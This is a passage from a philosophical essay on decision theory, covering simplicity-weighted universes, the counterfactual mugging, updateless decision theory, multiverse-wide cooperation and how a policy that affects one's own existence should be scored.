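Benya uses a thought experiment to explain why he thinks the simplicity weight falls too steeply. Imagine that a bell rings and a voice tells everybody on Earth that all mathematical universes exist and that no measure ranks them. If the voice is right, this is about to happen to some version of you, in a universe with a complicated program. (The commenter Shmi pointed out that it would be just as strange if the voice said the opposite, and Benya agreed. The event matters here more than the message.)

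Benya then considers a plan to act, until something this strange happens, as if there may be a real difference between existing and not existing, and to put some effort into working out what that difference could be. After a single such event, the plan is to switch to acting on the view that there is no measure.

With strict simplicity weights, this plan is silly if there is no measure. The agent spends its whole life acting on the wrong view in orderly universes, which have nearly all the weight, and gets things right only in disorderly ones, which have almost none. Yet the plan seems rather good to Benya, because he cares about a universe with one obviously disorderly event almost as much as about a universe without one. Also, if existence does turn out to be something real, he cares far more about whether he really gets hit by a car today than about whether his universe contains a strange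 event.

The second reason is ordinary caution about an uncertain theory, and it would apply whatever the weights were. The first has awkward consequences for the pumpkin example. If the pumpkin universe counted half as much as the lawful one, going out would have a weighted loss of 500, so the agent should stay indoors and take similar precautions against every other strange event. Such universes also couldn't all count half as much as the lawful one, because there is no limit to how many there are and their weights would add up to infinity.

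Benya could avoid this by giving a large total weight to the universes with one disorderly event and dividing it among the enormous number of possible events and dates. No particular event would then deserve a precaution, but it could still make sense to have a plan for whatever event occurs.

Simplicity weights already work a little like this. A program needs some bits to specify that the laws have one exception, and more bits to specify when it happens and what it is. The first bits set the total weight of all the one-exception universes, and the rest divide that weight among them. If it takes 10 bits to allow an exception, these universes together have at most about a thousandth of the lawful universe's weight. Benya apparently wants them to have considerably more.

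Garrabrant wrote that he had first reacted as Benya did, but that thinking about tapes had made him wonder whether he cared about simplicity that much. Benya replied that this did not address his point, since he was not complaining that simple machines got too much weight. He was willing to call a universe with one disorderly event "pretty simple" even though he thought its shortest program was long, so he was in effect judging simplicity by some other standard.

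### Other standards of simplicity, and other standards altogether

Even someone who measures simplicity by program length has to choose a universal Turing machine. Switching to one that needs a compiler longer than 20 bits could reverse the 20-bit difference between the lawful universe and the pumpkin universe.

In a comment on Benya's post, Dai explained why this had not worried the people who first used simplicity weights as probabilities. They did not have to claim that their weights were right, because if a program can compute the right weights, the simplicity weights are not too different from them, and both lead to the same predictions after enough observations.

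Using the wrong machine can cause only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose the agent always predicts whatever the universes with most of the remaining weight agree on. Each wrong prediction rules out those universes, which removes at least half of the remaining weight. The agent's actual universe is never ruled out, so if it started with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the agent can make at most n mistakes. Switching to a machine with a 100-bit compiler reduces that universe's starting weight by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰, which raises the limit by at most 100.

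A hundred extra mistakes is not many in a lifetime of observations, but one of them could be fatal. Matolcsi says he doesn't have unlimited evidence. When a friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, he wants to know now whether it is safe to go in. And if the weights express caring, two agents with different machines would have different values, and there may be no right weights for anybody's predictions to approach.

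Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, the last essay in the same sequence, accepts that the weights express how much one cares about each universe but rejects Garrabrant's choice of weights. Matolcsi is a mathematician by training and likes simplicity, but he gives only about 0.1% of his care to weightings based on it. He could just as well rank universes by how dramatic they are, giving 1/2 to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next and so on, since these weights also add up to 1.

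Matolcsi thinks simplicity appeals to us because we have already seen how well it works in physics, so he calls it "cheating" to treat it as the starting point before any observation. He imagines a voice from a burning bush announcing that this is the most just and merciful world, full of spirits and miracles, and giving a great explanation of why it contains evil. He asks whether you would walk away because you had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds.

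Matolcsi still wants to behave normally, and he justifies doing so by reasoning about policies. When a reader asked what there was to update if the weights were not probabilities, Matolcsi answered with the policy of getting a sword only if you have seen a lot of dragons. This policy does well both in worlds with dragons and in worlds without them. Because we have seen no dragons, following it means not getting a sword.

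The same reasoning applies to dramatic worlds in general. Our surroundings seem to follow a few simple laws, so what we do here has little effect on the most dramatic worlds unless there is some hidden connection. For example, a deity in the most dramatic world might raise its heirs in an orderly one. Matolcsi gives stories of this kind a weight of 0.1%, the same as he gives to simplicity, and then divides that by four because the stories are unnatural.

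On his figures, the direct effect on simple worlds is worth 0.1%, and the indirect effect on everything else is worth 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4, or about 0.025%. Simple worlds therefore account for 80% of what people in orderly surroundings can affect, and all the others for 20%. The exact size of the 0.1% hardly affects this split, since both parts are proportional to it. He then reduces the 20% to 1%, mostly because nobody knows what would help the other worlds. He says that the numbers are "kind of made up".

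The result depends on using 0.1% both for how much Matolcsi cares about simple worlds and for how plausible it is that orderly surroundings are a good place from which to influence dramatic ones. A reader asked why the two should be related, and Matolcsi replied that both depend on how weird it is to give special value to mathematically simple physics. If we keep the first figure at 0.1% but raise the second to 10%, the indirect effect becomes about 2.5%, and the dramatic and other worlds make up 96% of the total instead of 20%.

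The pumpkin universe is also harder for Matolcsi to dismiss than the dragons. Dragons would have appeared by now, so their absence counts against universes that contain them. But a universe that is orderly for 13.8 billion years and then drops pumpkins on everybody tomorrow has exactly our past, and it is arguably more dramatic than one where nothing happens. To ignore it, he has to give it little weight for some other reason, such as the number of different days on which the pumpkins might have fallen. Counting dates this way brings back much of the weighting by program length.

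Matolcsi names subjectivity as a major drawback of his approach, and worries that he can make up ad hoc weights until he gets the answer he wanted. kokotajlod's objection to Garrabrant is similar. Simplicity weights leave less room for this, because once someone chooses a machine, the program lengths determine how much each universe counts.

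## Which universes count as containing me?

The length of a universe's program determines how much that universe counts, but not whether it contains the agent. Garrabrant saw no difference between caring about all universes and caring only about those that contain him, because his actions do not change the others. Whether that is true depends on what counts as containing him.

The cancelling proof requires restricted concern to include every affected universe, meaning every universe whose history would differ if the agent's policy differed. If it does, and the proof's other conditions hold, the two kinds of concern agree. If it leaves one out, large enough stakes in that universe will make them disagree. Mistakenly counting a universe as containing the agent when nothing there depends on its policy doesn't change the ranking of policies.

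There are at least three ways to define "contains me":

- On the present-observations definition, somebody in the universe has exactly the observations and memories that I have now.
- On the shared-past definition, somebody in the universe had the same observations as me up to some chosen moment, whatever happened to them later.
- On the decision-procedure definition, something in the universe runs the procedure by which I make decisions, or accurately predicts what that procedure would decide.

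Anyone with my present observations also has my past, and presumably makes decisions as I do, so each definition includes more universes than the one above it.

### The counterfactual mugging

These definitions give different answers in Nesov's thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's decisions correctly and never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You had never heard of this game, and you will never meet Omega again.

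Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying looks like just a loss of $100.

We can treat the two results as two universes of equal weight and leave out all the universes that the game does not touch.

| What counts as containing me | Universes included | Score for paying | Score for refusing | Choice |
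|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present observations | Tails | −50 | 0 | Refuse |
| Shared past, up to just before the toss | Heads and tails | 4,950 | 0 | Pay |
| Decision procedure | Heads and tails | 4,950 | 0 | Pay |
| No restriction | Heads and tails | 4,950 | 0 | Pay |

The agent that counts only universes containing someone with its present observations refuses to pay. Nobody in the heads universe has just heard that the coin landed tails, so the agent ignores that universe even though its policy affects what happens there. Savage's P2 does not justify this omission, because it lets an agent ignore only cases where the options have the same consequences. In the heads universe, a policy of paying is worth $10,000 more than a policy of refusing.

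Readers disagreed about the case from the start. One argued that you should want to be the sort of person who pays, since such people have a half chance of $10,000, and that this means paying when Omega asks. Another answered that the coin has already landed, so the half chance is gone. Someone else imagined that while you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and the ticket loses. It was worth $5,000 when he bought it, so it seems fair to pay him back. But this case differs from Omega's because you will see Bob again and may want more favours from him, and because the prize didn't depend on whether you would have repaid him if the ticket lost.

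An agent with unrestricted concern must also consider universes with other predictors. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who asks for no money and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If No-mega's universes make up a share p of the combined weight, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about a third. No-mega still matters after the agent meets Omega, because an updateless agent keeps using its original weights. Another commenter pointed out that some universes contain the opposite being, who rewards people for being willing to pay. If the two beings are equally easy to describe, they cancel out, and the agent can ignore both when deciding whether to pay Omega.

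The agent's choice also depends on the relative weights of the heads and tails universes. If the toss depends on some detail of the starting state that a program has to specify anyway, heads and tails take about the same number of bits. But if the simplest laws make the coin land tails, a program for the heads universe needs an exception. Paying is still better if the exception takes six bits, because 10,000/64 is about 156, more than 100. At seven bits, 10,000/128 is about 78, so even an agent with unrestricted concern refuses. Nesov adds in a postscript that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all quantum branches. That rules out paying for the sake of people in other branches, but the agent could still pay for the sake of people in universes with a different starting state.

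### How Omega makes its prediction

An agent that uses its present observations to decide which universes contain it will sometimes pay. In the heads universe, Omega has to predict what you would do on tails. If it runs a detailed simulation of you, then somebody in the heads universe has all your memories and has just heard that the coin landed tails. That universe contains you, so you count the $10,000 and pay. If Omega works out your answer from things you have written, nobody there has your present observations, and you refuse. Omega reaches the same prediction either way, and it is hard to see why its method should matter.

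The 2023 blog post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (updateless decision theory) lists the possibility that you are Omega's simulation as one of four reasons to pay. This reason is fragile. If Omega tells a simulated person in the heads universe that the coin landed tails, Omega is no longer strictly honest. A rough simulation might not decide as you would. Omega could also simulate somebody who reasons exactly like you but wants staplers instead of paperclips, and then neither of you has much reason to do the other a favour.

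### Green skies and logical zombies

In Benya's version, Omega tells you that it tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. You and everybody else have seen a blue sky all your lives.

The shared-past definition now fails too. Wherever in your life you draw the line, nobody in the green-sky universe shares your past up to that point. If you draw it before your first observation, the definition lets in every universe that has an observer, because everyone's past is empty before their first observation.

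In 2010 Benya argued for refusing, because everyone has always known that the sky is blue, so nobody has ever had a reason to become a person who pays in this case. He later changed his mind, partly because of what he calls logical zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is usually a physical copy of a human without consciousness. A logical zombie is a person who could have existed but doesn't, because nobody ever runs the program that would compute their thoughts. Benya suspects that there are no logical zombies, because the world is probably big enough for every possible human mind to exist somewhere, but he still thinks the idea is useful.

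If somebody did run the program, it would compute the thought "I have experiences, so I exist". Benya considers what happens if every possible person reasons like this. Only the logical zombies are wrong, and their mistake normally does no harm because what they would decide affects nothing. The mistake matters in Omega's game, because if the sky had turned green, the person with your blue-sky memories would have been a logical zombie, and Omega would have acted on a prediction of that person's decision. Suppose you reason that you exist, so the sky stayed blue, so you should keep your $100. The logical zombie's program would lead to the same conclusion, and the green-sky universe would lose $10,000.

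Benya also describes a version with higher stakes, in which the coin has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. It has landed heads, and Omega lets you choose whether humanity gets a very good future or is destroyed. On tails, Omega would have provided the good future if it predicted that you would choose destruction on heads, and would have destroyed humanity otherwise. A policy of choosing destruction on heads gives humanity a 999 in 1,000 chance of survival, so Benya thinks you should choose destruction. He adds that you should be deeply sad as you do, because if you are conscious of making the choice, humanity is about to die. He would let observations change his beliefs and feelings, but not his policy.

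Some commenters doubted that anyone can predict a person's decision without running that person. One argued that a program that always works out what another program would have printed is an interpreter, so it runs the other program. Others replied that a predictor need not run the person. A programmer can tell, without launching any missiles, that some code would launch them, and someone's published comments may be enough to show that he would pay Omega.

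If they are right, the decision-procedure definition has to include universes where someone predicts the procedure's output, as well as those where the procedure runs. The word "accurately" is also too strict. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, then compared with refusing, paying costs $50 on average and raises the expected prize by 5,000 × (2q − 1) dollars, so it is worthwhile once q is above 50.5%. A universe can therefore count as affected even if its predictor does only slightly better than chance.

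### Correlated agents in distant universes

My policy might also matter in a universe where nothing runs or predicts my decision procedure, but somebody reasons much as I do. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each choose, without contact, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating earns each other player $2, and defecting earns the defector $5. Whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by defecting. But if all twenty reason alike and therefore make the same choice, each gets $38 if they cooperate and $5 if they defect.

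Oesterheld applies this to agents who will never meet. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering may live where little suffering is left. She can produce either one more unit of what she values or 100 units of what agents elsewhere value, such as art and science. In another universe, an art lover who has nearly run out of ways to make her world more interesting could easily relieve a lot of suffering. If the two think alike, the first agent's decision to promote art gives her evidence that the art lover is relieving suffering.

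Suppose that if I help, I lose 1 unit of value in universe A, which has weight 1/2. Helping also makes it one percentage point more likely that a like-minded agent in universe C, which has weight 1/4, does something worth 300 units to me. The expected gain is 0.01 × 300 × 1/4 = 0.75 and the loss is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so with unrestricted concern I help if I treat the correlation as influence. With restricted concern under the decision-procedure definition, I don't help, because C doesn't count as containing me. The agent there runs a slightly different procedure, and nobody there predicts mine.

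Many decision theorists would not treat the correlation as influence. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, and nothing I do causes anything in C. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for, and its critics say this leads to absurd choices. Oesterheld discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's chewing gum example. In a study, 90% of gum chewers die of throat abscesses, but only 10% of other people do. The difference comes from a gene that causes abscesses and also makes people want gum. Gum itself lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% in people with the gene and from 11% to 8% in people without it. It would be foolish to give up gum to avoid bad news about your genes, and it might also be foolish to help strangers to get good news about universe C.

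Oesterheld replies that the gene influences the decision from outside, whereas agents with the same decision algorithm are linked by logic. If my algorithm outputs "cooperate", so does every other copy of it. This reply is convincing for exact copies, but the decision-procedure definition already covers those. Someone who only reasons somewhat like me may not share my algorithm, just a habit of thought with its own causes, and that looks more like the gene.

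Perhaps I correlate only with close copies of myself. They would mostly share my values, so we would gain little from trading favours. Oesterheld doubts that correlation is so limited, because people with very different values can use the same decision theory. He accepts that cooperating because of correlation gives you no evidence about what people who reject that reasoning will do, so there is no point in cooperating with 19 players who all make fun of the idea.

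He also considers agents who tend to do the opposite of what I do. He expects evolution to produce few of them, and there is a mathematical limit on how much they can matter. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C agree. Among n agents who either cooperate or don't, the average covariance between two agents' choices, a measure of how much the choices tend to match, can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). For 20 agents, the lower limit is about −0.013.

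Oesterheld expects the correlation with most individual agents to be weak and relies on there being a great many of them. If my cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, I can expect ten million more to do so. Simplicity weights limit how far large numbers can help, because the weights of all universes add up to at most 1. A billion agents in one simple universe could matter a great deal, but a billion universes with long programs might hardly matter.

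### Is the equivalence true only by definition?

Dai's updateless decision theory needs no definition of "contains me". McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes an agent that starts with a list of programs. It considers every policy f and every combination E of histories that the programs might produce, one history per program. A function M(f, E), called a mathematical intuition, gives the probability that the programs would produce those histories if the agent followed f. The agent then picks the policy with the highest value of

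EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every combination E,

where U(E) is how good that combination would be. Each program in fact has only one output. The probabilities express the agent's uncertainty about what that output is, including its uncertainty about parts that depend on its own decision.

If value adds up across programs, those whose histories have the same probabilities under every f make no difference to which f is best. The affected universes are the programs for which these probabilities vary with f. Two agents with different mathematical intuitions could therefore disagree about which universes they affect. For example, one might think its own policy affects the like-minded agent in C, while the other might not.

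Suppose we now say that a universe contains me if my policy affects it. My policy then cannot affect any excluded universe, but only because the definition rules it out. Garrabrant's remark that his actions do not change the universes that don't contain him would be a tautology.

The decision-procedure definition isn't quite so empty, because it saves the equivalence only if my policy makes no difference except where something runs or predicts my decision procedure, and that could be false. If we count only this kind of dependence as influence, the condition holds and the two kinds of concern agree. If looser correlations also count, we have to widen the definition to include every universe with a similar enough reasoner, and the only reason to choose a particular threshold of similarity is that universes below it are unaffected.

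Even the narrower version requires the agent to care about everything of value in the green-sky universe, where the agent exists only as a prediction and nobody has ever shared its memories. This makes restricted concern less modest than it seemed when it left out worlds the agent could have nothing to do with.

### What happens as I learn?

Under the present-observations definition, each new observation removes some universes from the agent's concern. This usually doesn't change what the agent does. Oesterheld gives the example of biting into an apple that tastes foul. You throw it away, as you would have planned to do if it tasted foul. Your choice changes nothing in the universes where the apple tastes good, so they don't affect which option is best, whether or not you still care about them.

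In the counterfactual mugging, by contrast, somebody in the heads universe and somebody in the tails universe both have the agent's observations just before the toss, so the agent wants to pay if the coin lands tails. Once it has landed tails, the agent wants to refuse. If it had known about the game, it could have signed a contract with a third party, as Nesov suggests, under which it loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega. The earlier self should be willing to spend up to $4,950 on such a contract. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that followers of causal and evidential decision theory also refuse when Omega asks, but would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

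In a version from an online discussion, Omega asks the agent for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. Whichever result it sees, an agent that goes by present observations wants its counterpart in the other universe to pay, but has no reason to pay itself. It therefore always ends up with nothing, while an agent that cares about both universes always ends up with $9,900. One participant objected that an agent might know that it acts the same way on heads and tails, and so pay without caring about the other universe. This objection no longer works if Omega asks for $200 on tails, because the two decisions then differ.

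Learning can also destroy influence that depends on correlation. In one of Oesterheld's stories, a postal worker who can predict the players' choices almost perfectly tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your own choice is then hardly any evidence about theirs, so you defect too. The other players hear similar news and reason the same way, and nearly all of them miss out on the $38.

To avoid these losses, an agent could resolve to follow, from now on, whatever policy it would now want to commit itself to. In effect, it switches to the shared-past definition, with the day of the resolution as the chosen moment. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes two limits. The resolution gives the agent no reason to pay if Omega asked before the agent made it. If Omega made its prediction before the resolution but asks afterwards, a causal decision theorist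 still refuses, because the resolution cannot have caused an earlier prediction, but an evidential decision theorist can pay, because the resolution is evidence of what Omega predicted.

An agent that cares about the heads universe for its own sake doesn't need to have resolved in advance to pay, so it can pay even if it meets Omega before it has had a chance to make any resolutions. This stops working if Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even. The digit is the same in every universe, so once the agent knows it is even, there is no universe with an odd digit for the agent to care about. The agent might still pay if it thought that Omega had made the opposite bet about the same digit in some other universe.

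### Three designs for a selfish agent

Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* finds the same instability in ordinary selfishness. He describes three ways to design a selfish agent.

| What the agent values | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| What it perceives, as with AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximize a reward signal | It refuses the mugger, although beforehand it would want to pay |
| The state of the world, judged by fixed values that include a detailed description of the agent itself | Humans are not born with such a description in their brains |
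| Everyone's welfare at first, but after each observation only that of people who have made the same observation | It refuses the mugger, although beforehand it would want to pay |

Dai's agent, whose concern narrows, is close to an agent with restricted concern under the present-observations definition. But Dai's agent stops caring about people, whereas an agent with restricted concern stops caring about whole universes and still values everyone in the rest.

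In a comment, Dai gives a case without a predictor in which this matters. You are about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. If you are selfish, you want that copy to choose the two units, but if the copy is selfish in the same way, it will take the one. Caring only about universes that contain you does not lead to this conflict, because both copies live in the same universe and both count.

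One commenter doubted that a selfish agent needs a description of itself, since it could point to itself instead. A computer can store the memory address of some data without copying the data, and the address still works if someone moves the whole machine. On a different machine, the same address would refer to something else. Similarly, if a person were copied, the copy's pointer to "me" would refer to the copy, which is how the conflict between the copies arises.

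An artificial agent with narrowing concern would freeze its current values, because that would serve them best. Dai thinks humans have other options. We might decide that letting observations change our values was a mistake, and rewind them to an earlier state. If we rewound them to before our first observation, we would no longer be selfish. Or we might keep our inconsistent way of deciding because we value not being too alien. Dai did not know which to choose. An agent with restricted concern would give up the restriction by rewinding that far, since before its first observation it has no basis for excluding any universe.

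In a comment to Benya, Dai considered a middle position in which an agent still cares about universes it has left behind, but cares less. He imagined a mugging with a prize of $101 and a payment of $100. A fully updateless agent pays and gains an average of 50 cents. If the agent counts the heads universe at a fraction k of its original weight, it pays only if 101 × k is more than 100, so k must be above about 0.99. With the usual prize of $10,000, k only has to be above 0.01.

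At k = 0.9, the earlier and later selves disagree only about prizes between $100 and about $111, so the instability is much smaller. It would grow if k applied again after every observation. A universe that diverged from ours 44 observations ago would then have less than 1% of its original weight, and the agent would refuse even a mugging with a $10,000 prize if the coin was tossed that long ago. Dai also suggested splitting the agent's values into a part about other people, which stays updateless, and a part about itself, which changes with observation. That is closer to ordinary human selfishness, but the selfish part is still unstable.

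### Does an earlier self have any authority?

The argument so far has assumed that it is a fault if your earlier self wants to bind your later one. Anthony DiGiovanni rejects this assumption in *Against dynamic consistency*. He draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats you today and you tomorrow as separate decision-makers with different evidence. On this view, your earlier self can bind you if it has the means, but wanting or even intending you to pay does not oblige you to, just as one person's support for a social norm does not oblige everyone else to follow it. If the two selves together do worse than they could have, that is the result of decisions by two agents, neither of whom controlled the whole sequence.

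An obvious reply is that my later self shares my values and so should want the same result. DiGiovanni agrees about the values, but says the later self knows how things turned out and can't make the better result more likely. He illustrates this with a story by Derek Parfit, in which a driver rescues a stranded hitchhiker from the desert only because he predicts the hitchhiker will pay him once they reach the city. Suppose the hitchhiker's mother, who values her child's survival as much as the hitchhiker does, meets them there, and the frail and harmless driver demands that she burn $5. It would be strange to say she must do so now that her child is safe, and DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker in the city is in the same position.

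People do get their future selves to do things, such as going to the gym. DiGiovanni answers that the later self then has its own reasons, such as the effort already made or guilt about breaking a promise. He finds it hard to imagine feeling the same about money in front of him. He accepts that it may be sensible to convince yourself beforehand that paying is rational, but notes that people appeal to updatelessness even when no earlier self existed who could have wanted to bind them, as in Benya's green-sky case.

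Philosophers had already argued about whether a decision rule is at fault if its followers need to bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in 2004 by arguing that it does not count against a rule if it leads people to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) shows that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a way to recommend paying without claiming that rational choice requires it, by treating paying as something like cooperation with your past self.

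Dai questioned DiGiovanni's view in an online exchange, arguing that agents that can change themselves will often stop letting observations narrow their concern, and so will the agents they create. Most agents would then be updateless, and Dai found it strange that the correct way to reason, on DiGiovanni's view, would be so rare. DiGiovanni answered that those agents had predecessors who actually bound them, and that he has no such predecessors.

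Dai then asked which moment a person should choose when binding themselves. If you bind yourself to the outlook you have today, you might reflect that at 15 you would have bound yourself to the outlook you had then, if you had known about the idea, and go back to that one instead. Dai saw nothing to prevent this, and the same reasoning leads to even earlier outlooks. Another reader asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have the power to bind them.

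If DiGiovanni's defence succeeds, it is rational for an agent that goes by its present observations to refuse Omega. That agent still disagrees with one that cares about all universes, which can accept that its earlier selves have no authority and still pay, because the heads universe matters to it now.

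## What if my choice affects whether I exist?

The cancelling proof depends on sorting the universes once, before comparing policies, into those that contain the agent and those that do not. That is impossible if a universe contains the agent under one policy but not another. For example, a being might decide whether to create a person by predicting how that person would behave.

In 2014, Benya examined such cases by comparing three rules for choosing a policy. The rules differ in how they treat the deciding observer, meaning anyone who faces the decision with exactly the observations the agent has when making it. This matches the present-observations definition of "contains me", so someone with the agent's body and childhood who never faces the decision does not count.

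Let Here(u, π) be 1 if universe u contains the deciding observer when the agent's policy is π, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights of all universes add up to 1.

- Under the updateless rule, the agent picks the policy with the highest All(π), the score for unrestricted concern. It makes no difference where the deciding observer exists.
- Under naive updating, the agent works out how likely each universe is, given that the deciding observer exists and the policy is π. It then picks the policy with the highest expected value by those probabilities. The score is Average(π) = Mine(π) ÷ Share(π), where Share(π) = Σ w(u) × Here(u, π) is the total weight of the universes that contain the deciding observer.
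- Under the zero rule, the agent picks the policy with the highest Mine(π) = Σ w(u) × Here(u, π) × V(u, π). It keeps its original weights but gives value zero to any universe without the deciding observer.

Benya's *SUDT* presents the updateless rule as a toy version of Dai's theory. One lists the possible worlds, the situations in which the agent might have to decide, and the actions open to it in each. The zero rule is a precise version of restricted concern. Mine(π) was previously a sum over a fixed set of universes, but now that set can change with π.

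### When the zero rule and naive updating agree

If the agent's policy doesn't affect which universes contain the deciding observer, Share(π) is the same number D for every policy, and D is positive as long as the deciding observer exists somewhere. Average(π) is then Mine(π)/D, so Average and Mine rank the policies in the same order, and naive updating and the zero rule recommend the same policy.

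The updateless rule can still give a different answer from both. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent pays under the updateless rule but refuses under the other two.

The proof still works if the policy affects which universes contain the deciding observer, as long as it does not affect the total weight of those universes.

### A button that cannot save anyone

In Benya's main example, Omega put you to sleep in 2014 and wakes you in 2100. By then humanity has either flourished or died out, with equal chance. Omega may hand you a button that does nothing except cost you something if you press it. (Benya originally attached a terrible harm to the button, but agreed after a reader's complaint that losing a dollar would have made the same point.)

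Omega offers you the button if either humanity survived and Omega predicted that you would press it, or humanity died out and Omega predicted that you would refuse. Otherwise you wake up at the same time without a button. Suppose humanity's survival has a value of 1,000, pressing has a value of −1, and Omega's prediction is wrong 1% of the time.

| Universe | Weight | If your policy is to press | If your policy is to refuse |
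|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives, prediction right | 0.495 | Button, value 999 | No button, value 1,000 |
| Humanity survives, prediction wrong | 0.005 | No button, value 1,000 | Button, value 1,000 |
| Humanity dies out, prediction right | 0.495 | No button, value 0 | Button, value 0 |
| Humanity dies out, prediction wrong | 0.005 | Button, value −1 | No button, value 0 |

The updateless rule counts all four rows. Pressing scores 499.5 and refusing scores 500, so the agent refuses. The difference of 0.5 is the loss from pressing multiplied by the one-half chance of being offered the button.

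Under the zero rule, only the cells with a button count. Pressing scores 0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1 = 494.5, and refusing scores 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. The agent presses, and would still press if pressing cost 979 instead of 1. With a cost of 1, the agent presses as long as Omega predicts correctly at least slightly more than 50% of the time.

Nothing the agent does affects whether humanity survives, as we can see by splitting the unrestricted score as before:

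| Policy | Universes with the deciding observer | Universes without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 494.5 | 5 | 499.5 |
| Refuse | 5 | 495 | 500 |

Choosing to press moves 490 points from the universes that the agent ignores to those that it counts. Humanity survives in the same two rows as before, but now the deciding observer is nearly always in one of them. An agent that looks only at the middle column sees a gain of 489.5 and acts as if it had saved humanity, although its choice changes only which universes contain someone holding the button.

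Naive updating leads to the same choice. Each policy gives the deciding observer a total weight of 0.5, so both scores double, to 989 for pressing and 10 for refusing. Once offered the button, an agent that plans to press assigns a 99% probability to humanity having survived, while an agent that plans to refuse assigns 1%. Naive updating uses different probabilities for each policy, then treats the difference as an effect of the policy.

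Pressing the button differs from taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in that box only if it predicted that you would leave a second box, containing $1,000, untouched. One might defend pressing by comparing the two, since many people who favor taking only the closed box say that your choice is linked to the prediction, as it is here. But committing in advance to take only the closed box would lead the predictor to put in the million, while committing in advance to press would not make humanity any more likely to survive, because Omega uses its prediction only to decide whether to offer you the button.

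Benya considers repairing naive updating by having the agent discard a universe only if the deciding observer would be absent from it under every policy. Each of the four universes above contains the deciding observer under one of the two policies, so the agent discards none of them and refuses. The repair gives the proof a fixed set of universes again. But it doesn't help in the counterfactual mugging, because under every policy, nobody in the heads universe has heard that the coin landed tails.

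Benya also finds the repair ad hoc because it depends on which options one considers. Suppose universes A and D have equal weight, and D contains a predictor. Option x is worth 10 in A and 0 in D, while y is worth 9 in A and 5 in D. The deciding observer exists in A under every option, but in D only under a third option, z, which would be a disaster in both universes. If the agent overlooks z, it discards D and chooses x. If it notices z, it has to keep D and so chooses y, even though it would never take z.

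Another response is that the agent under the zero rule is not making a mistake, because it has unusual preferences. Benya accepts this for an agent that really has them. Such an agent would be updateless, with values that happen to assign zero to universes where it doesn't face the decision, and it should press the button. But he doubts that anyone has these preferences. An agent with them would not care even about a person who was exactly like it until five seconds ago and then did not receive a button.

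### What is a universe without me worth?

In ordinary expected utility theory, the zero point of the utility scale is arbitrary. Adding 50 to the value of every outcome changes no choices, just as switching from Celsius to Kelvin doesn't change which of two rooms is warmer. This is true of both the updateless rule and naive updating, because adding a constant c to all values adds c to every policy's score.

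Under the zero rule, adding a constant c to all values adds c × Share(π) to the score, because universes without the deciding observer stay at zero. If two policies give the deciding observer different total weights, adding c can change which policy scores higher.

The button in 2100 does not show this, because both policies give the deciding observer a weight of 0.5. Benya therefore suggests a case in which Omega creates you only if it predicts that you will press a button. Suppose again that Omega errs 1% of the time and that pressing subtracts 1 from the world's value, which is otherwise 10 whether or not you are in it. The table gives the scores on this scale and after subtracting 20 from all values.

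| Rule | Press | Refuse | Press, after subtracting 20 | Refuse, after subtracting 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless | 9.01 | 10 | −10.99 | −10 |
| Naive updating | 9 | 10 | −11 | −10 |
| Zero rule | 8.91 | 0.10 | −10.89 | −0.10 |

Under the first two rules, the agent refuses on both scales. Under the zero rule, it presses on the first scale and refuses on the second, although no outcome has become better or worse relative to the others. The zero rule counts absence as 0, so the agent tries to bring itself into existence when a world is worth 10 on the first scale, and tries to avoid existing when the same world is worth −10 on the second.

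To make the rule independent of the scale, we have to give absence a value of its own. If every universe without the deciding observer is worth a, the score becomes

Mine(π) + a × (1 − Share(π)),

and adding a constant to everything, including a, no longer changes any choice. The zero rule is the special case where a is 0. On the original scale, pressing now scores 8.91 + 0.01a and refusing scores 0.10 + 0.99a, so the agent presses if a is below about 9 and refuses if it is higher.

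If I care only about universes that contain me, I am indifferent between any two universes that lack me. This does not settle whether I prefer a universe that contains me to one that does not, or how much I would give up for it, so it does not determine a. The value of a did not matter while membership was fixed, because absence contributed the same amount to every policy's score.

In a comment on *SUDT*, drnickbone proposed values of this kind. He considered an agent that could face a good or bad future in which it exists, or a good or bad future in which it doesn't. The agent values the two futures without it equally, ranking them below the good future with it and above the bad one. Drnickbone used these values to defend refusing to give up anything for a universe that one's observations have ruled out.

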